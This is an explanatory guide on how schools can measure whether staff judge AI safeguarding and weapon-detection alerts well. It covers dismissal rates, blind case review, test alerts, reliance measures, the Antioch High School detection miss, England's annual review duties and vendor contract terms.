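Suppose a school reviews 200 alerts, all recommending action, and finds that 60 were real concerns and 140 were false alarms. Staff had dismissed 48 of the 200, an override rate of 24%. The school then tries two new versions of the alert screen, each on another 200 alerts with the same mix.

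| Screen | Real concerns dismissed | False alarms dismissed | Override rate | Share of false alarms correctly dismissed | Share of real concerns wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 60 | 42 of 140 | 24% | 30% | 10% |
| First redesign | 6 of 60 | 84 of 140 | 45% | 60% | 10% |
| Second redesign | 30 of 60 | 60 of 140 | 45% | 43% | 50% |

A head teacher who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two redesigns apart, because both raise it to 45%. With the first, staff catch twice as many false alarms as before without missing more children. With the second, they miss 30 real concerns, half of the total, which is slightly worse than the roughly 27 they would have missed by dismissing 90 alerts at random.

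The school should therefore report the last two columns:

share of false alarms correctly dismissed = false alarms dismissed ÷ all false alarms

share of real concerns wrongly dismissed = real concerns dismissed ÷ all real concerns

The check needs both measures, because staff who dismissed every alert would score 100% on the first. The override rate also depends on the mix of false alarms and real concerns. If a better classifier cut the false alarms from 140 to 40 and still flagged all 60 real concerns, staff using the first redesign would go from overriding 45% of alerts to 30% without judging them any differently.

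*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI's advice from how well they distinguish between the situations they face. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

### Reviewing a sample of decisions

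To calculate the two rates, somebody has to find out which alerts were real. The DSL shouldn't review her own decisions, but a DSL from a neighbouring school could do it if the two schools have a lawful basis for sharing the records. The reviewer should read a random sample of both accepted and dismissed alerts without knowing which ones staff accepted. Reviewing only dismissed alerts would find the children staff missed, but not the false alarms they acted on.

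If she samples the two groups at different rates, the calculation has to allow for it. Suppose she reads all 48 alerts that staff dismissed on the original screen and half of the 152 that they accepted. She finds 6 real concerns among the dismissed alerts and 27 among the accepted ones. Because she read only half of the accepted alerts, she doubles the 27 to 54. Staff therefore wrongly dismissed about 6 of 60 real concerns, or 10%. Without the doubling, the figure would be 6 of 33, or 18%, which overstates their error rate. At 15 minutes each, these 124 alerts would take 31 hours to read, so most schools will want a smaller sample.

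After recording her own view, the reviewer should look at the reason staff gave and how long they spent on the alert. If someone closed an alert in four seconds as "schoolwork" and it was schoolwork, the figures count the decision as correct, but it's a poor example of questioning the tool.

### Deciding what was a real concern

The school may never learn whether Daniel was in danger. If reviewers count a concern as real only if harm follows, they will record a false alarm whenever staff help a child in time. A more workable test is whether the child needed someone to do something, even just have a conversation, given what staff knew or could reasonably have found out.

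Two reviewers should answer separately before they discuss their answers, and they should expect to disagree. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of decisions by clinical AI, reports a pilot in which ten annotators judged the same 50 cases. It measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.28 for whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 for whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 for whether it was unacceptable. These were medical questions, but safeguarding reviewers will probably also disagree more about how serious a concern was than about whether there was one.

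The audit's procedure for later decisions in each case is worth borrowing. Annotators see only the evidence available when each decision was made, and they can answer "cannot determine". For some protection against hindsight, a school's reviewers could likewise judge an alert before learning what happened next, then read the later record and note whether it changes their minds.

The school should report the undecided cases instead of forcing an answer. Suppose the reviewers could not settle 8 of the 42 dismissed alerts that the audit counted as false alarms. If all 8 were false alarms, staff wrongly dismissed 6 of 60 real concerns (10%). If all 8 were real concerns, staff wrongly dismissed 14 of 68 (21%).

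### How much a single school can learn

Chance adds further uncertainty. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If staff wrongly dismiss 6 of 60 real concerns, p is 0.1, n is 60, and the interval runs from about 5% to 20%. Staff who wrongly dismiss one real concern in twenty could produce this result, and so could staff who dismiss one in five. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so reviewers should treat four alerts about one pupil's bad week as a single case.

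A school can still detect a disastrous change such as the second redesign, whose interval of 38% to 62% is well clear of the original. But a rise from 6 misses to 9 could easily be bad luck. To measure a 10% rate to within about three percentage points, a school would need roughly 380 real concerns. The invented school of 2,000 pupils, with 18 real alerts a month, would take 21 months to collect them, and by then the staff or the software might have changed. Schools that use the same product could pool their figures if they agree on what counts as real, though a good average might hide one school where nobody has time to read the alerts.

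### Test alerts

A test alert is an invented alert for which the school already knows the right answer. Airports have used the idea for years in *threat image projection*, where software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately shows a message that it was a test.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who scored higher were also more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. But each screener's score became reasonably reliable only after about 100 tests, when reliability reached 0.7. At that level, 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences between them and the rest is luck.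 Buser and colleagues cite advice to aim for at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person.

The formula they use to predict reliability can show what fewer tests would be worth:

reliability = 0.7k ÷ [1 + 0.7(k − 1)], where k is the number of tests divided by 100

If DSLs differed from one another about as much as these screeners did, ten tests would give a reliability of only 0.19, and reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests. The airport put test images into 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the invented school would add three or four test alerts to its 117 alerts each month and take about two and a half years to reach 100 tests. A school therefore can't use test alerts to grade its DSL, but it can use them to check whether an alert reaches the right person, whether she can open the whole document, and whether everyone receives the cancellation.

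Tests might also keep staff alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*). Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among L-like shapes, with a T present in only 10% of ordinary trials. Adding trials with known targets and feedback helped students find more Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the added trials. Spotting letters is very different from reading a child's message, but the result suggests that a school that tests only with self-harm messages shouldn't expect staff to get better at noticing grooming.

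The tests should include mistakes that are hard to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. A school that plants only absurd alerts will overestimate how well its staff catch errors. It also needs test alerts that describe a real concern but are labelled "low", or staff may learn to pass the tests by dismissing alerts.

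A badly run test could hurt a child, so some precautions seem essential, although nobody appears to have tried them in schools:

- The alert concerns a fictional pupil, because a test in a real child's name could end up in her file or lead to a call home.
- The software blocks the test from reaching parents, police, children's services or the vendor's night staff.
- The software reveals the test as soon as the DSL records a decision and before she contacts anyone, and a colleague who knows about it is on hand in case this fails.
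- Staff know that the school uses tests, and the school sends none when real alerts are waiting.
- For weapon detection, staff practise only in announced drills, with the word "DRILL" across every image so that a screenshot carries it too.

A fictional pupil has no form tutor, so a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) who asks around will quickly discover the test. She has arguably passed by asking, but the test can't show how she would have interpreted the answer.

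### Recording a view before and after the rating

On Daniel's redesigned screen, his DSL gives her own view before she sees the severity label. If the software keeps both this view and her final decision, the school can estimate how the label affects her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four categories for cases where a person's first view differs from the AI's, as when the DSL's first view differs from the label.

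| Her first view | The tool's rating | Her final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her view | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to match the tool | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to match the tool | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her view | Incorrect self-reliance |

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in the first two rows where she keeps her view. *Relative AI reliance* is the share in the last two rows where she changes it. Suppose reviewers settle 30 alerts on which she and the tool first disagreed. She was right about 20 and kept her view on 15 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. The tool was right about the other 10 and she changed her view on 4, so her relative AI reliance is 40%. She resists the tool's wrong ratings fairly well but also resists most of its correct ones, so she may need to see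 more examples where the tool detected something she had missed.

A simpler measure is how often someone switches to the system's answer after disagreeing with it, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. Hers is 9 in 30, which doesn't show either the strength or the weakness. In *EduPanel*, experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct rating, so their revision rate was a poor indicator of whether the AI was right.

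These measures don't cover cases where her first view already matches the rating, because nobody can tell whether the tool influenced her. They don't cover "unclear" answers either, so the school should count those separately. The measures also come from a young field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which included novices as participants, and found little agreement on which measures to use.

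### Comparing groups of pupils

Average rates can hide worse treatment of some pupils. Suppose 12 of the 60 real concerns in the original audit were about pupils who speak English as an additional language. Staff wrongly dismissed 3 of these (25%) and 3 of the other 48 (6%). If staff were equally likely to dismiss a real concern in either group, at least 3 of the 6 misses would still fall in the smaller group about 9% of the time. The difference is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment, but it is a good reason to reread the three cases and check, for example, whether staff took an unusual phrase for a language mistake.

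Schools could make the same comparison for disabled pupils, for boys and girls, and for ethnic groups, as long as the numbers aren't so small that a report would identify a child. If they try enough comparisons, though, one will probably look alarming by chance. They should also check that the tool can handle the languages their pupils use, as the UK Safer Internet Centre advises, since a message it can't process may never become an alert.

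### Asking staff

A survey can find reasons that the logs don't contain. Questions about events, such as "In the past month, did you escalate an alert you thought was wrong?" and "How often did you close one without opening the document?", are better than "Do you trust the tool?" Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Five questions once a term would probably be enough. In a school with one DSL and one deputy, no survey is anonymous, so someone from outside could talk to them instead.

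The number of formal disputes is also hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. A year without disputes could mean that the alerts were good or that staff had given up challenging them.

### Looking for misses where there was no alert

All the checks so far begin with an alert. To find children the tool missed, a school has to look at activity that triggered no alert, but random sampling is inefficient. In the invented school, the tool misses 2 children among 1,883 unflagged pupils, and a random sample of 100 of these pupils would include at least one of them about 10% of the time. Reading text that scored just below the threshold should find more, but an adult would be reading private writing by children nobody suspected of being at risk. The school should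 limit this check to a few items and one trained reader, and cover it in its data protection impact assessment.

This method also can't find problems that the tool has no way of detecting. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows this problem in a simulation of checks on American food assistance payments. When people reviewed only the cases that an AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions met their error target, even if the AI caught every error it was capable of catching. When people also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way, 25 met the target with a less sensitive AI. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the same problem applies in schools.

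Once a year, staff could list the children about whom a teacher, friend or parent raised a concern without knowing of any alert, and check whether the tool had flagged them too. If it had flagged 8 of 20, it caught about 40% of the kinds of concern that people notice, although with so few children anything from 22% to 61% is plausible. Staff should then look at the other 12. Perhaps 3 had written something on a school account that scored too low, and 9 had written nothing there. A lower threshold might have caught the 3. The tool had nothing to flag for the other 9, so a lack of alerts is little evidence that children are safe.

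The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville shows the same problem with cameras. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing one student and wounding another before he killed himself. The school's Omnilert gun detection was active but raised no alert. A district spokesperson said the shooter was too far away, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert told Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the location had cameras, but the shooter had not brandished the gun in view of those running detection. The company has since advised schools to turn detection on for all eligible cameras.

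Gizmodo reports that the same system did detect police officers' guns when they arrived. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, the company's chief executive said that this was "not an issue of malfunction". He may be right about the software, but for the school it was still a miss, and an accuracy figure that counted only guns in view of working detectors would leave it out. A school should keep a map of which cameras run detection and which rooms they don't cover, and make sure staff know about the gaps.

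People at Antioch already had reasons to worry about the student. Undark reports that he had a history of violence and threats and had recently been suspended for threatening another student with a box cutter. Reviewers who looked only at the cameras would not have considered whether a different response to him would have prevented the shooting, though it is impossible to know.

### What annual reviews in England must cover

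The Department for Education's 2026 statutory guidance says that, at least once every academic year, the senior leader should review how well filtering and monitoring work. The review should include checks that filtering works on all internet-connected devices in all relevant locations, and the school should record those checks. As SWGfL notes, earlier editions were less explicit about the timing.

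The department's more detailed standard adds that the responsible governor should take part. It calls for another review when the school identifies a safeguarding risk, changes its working practices, introduces new technology, alters its network or has a major software update. The log of checks should show who tested what, when, and what they did as a result.

Neither document calls for schools to measure how well staff judge alerts. A school could do all the required checks and never discover that its DSL dismisses half the real concerns. But under the standard, the review should consider what checks take place and how staff handle the resulting actions. The two dismissal rates, the undecided cases and the known misses would fit in that review, on a single page for governors.

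### What to require in the contract

Many of these checks depend on data that the vendor holds, and a school is in a much better position to ask for that data before it signs a contract. Gaggle did not fully answer the records request in Lawrence.

| Term | What the vendor should provide |
|---|---|
| Alert logs | An exportable record of each alert's time, category, score, threshold and severity, and of every decision on it, including items that the vendor's reviewers discarded |
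| Error figures | The number of false alarms and known misses, the totals from which any percentage comes, and an explanation of who decided what was real |
| Notice of changes | Written warning before a change to the model, keywords or thresholds, with its effect on a fixed sample of past items |
| Disputed alerts | An answer by a set deadline, and a yearly count of disputes, results and changes made |

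The totals matter because vendors can offer impressive numbers that don't measure errors. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but nobody can calculate its detection rate without knowing how many it missed. Vendors should also count guns outside the cameras' view as misses, though they may list these separately.

Schools also need to be told about changes for the annual review. A school can't carry out an extra review after a major update it doesn't know about, and if the vendor replaces the model in February, an audit from the autumn may not describe the new one.

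The contract also has to specify how long the logs are kept. The UK Safer Internet Centre wants schools to know what data a monitoring system stores, where and for how long. Reviewers need the flagged text until they finish the year's audit, but what children write can be very private. One compromise is to remove the text and names from the audit file after the audit and keep the scores, decisions and findings for comparison with later years. Safeguarding records would still follow their own retention rules.

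Finally, the school needs to be able to cancel its contract if the figures are wrong or never arrive. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv, which makes AI-based entry scanners, had made deceptive advertising claims about the scanners' ability to detect weapons. A 2024 settlement required the company to let schools cancel their contracts. A school can include the same right in its own contract so it doesn't have to wait for a regulator.
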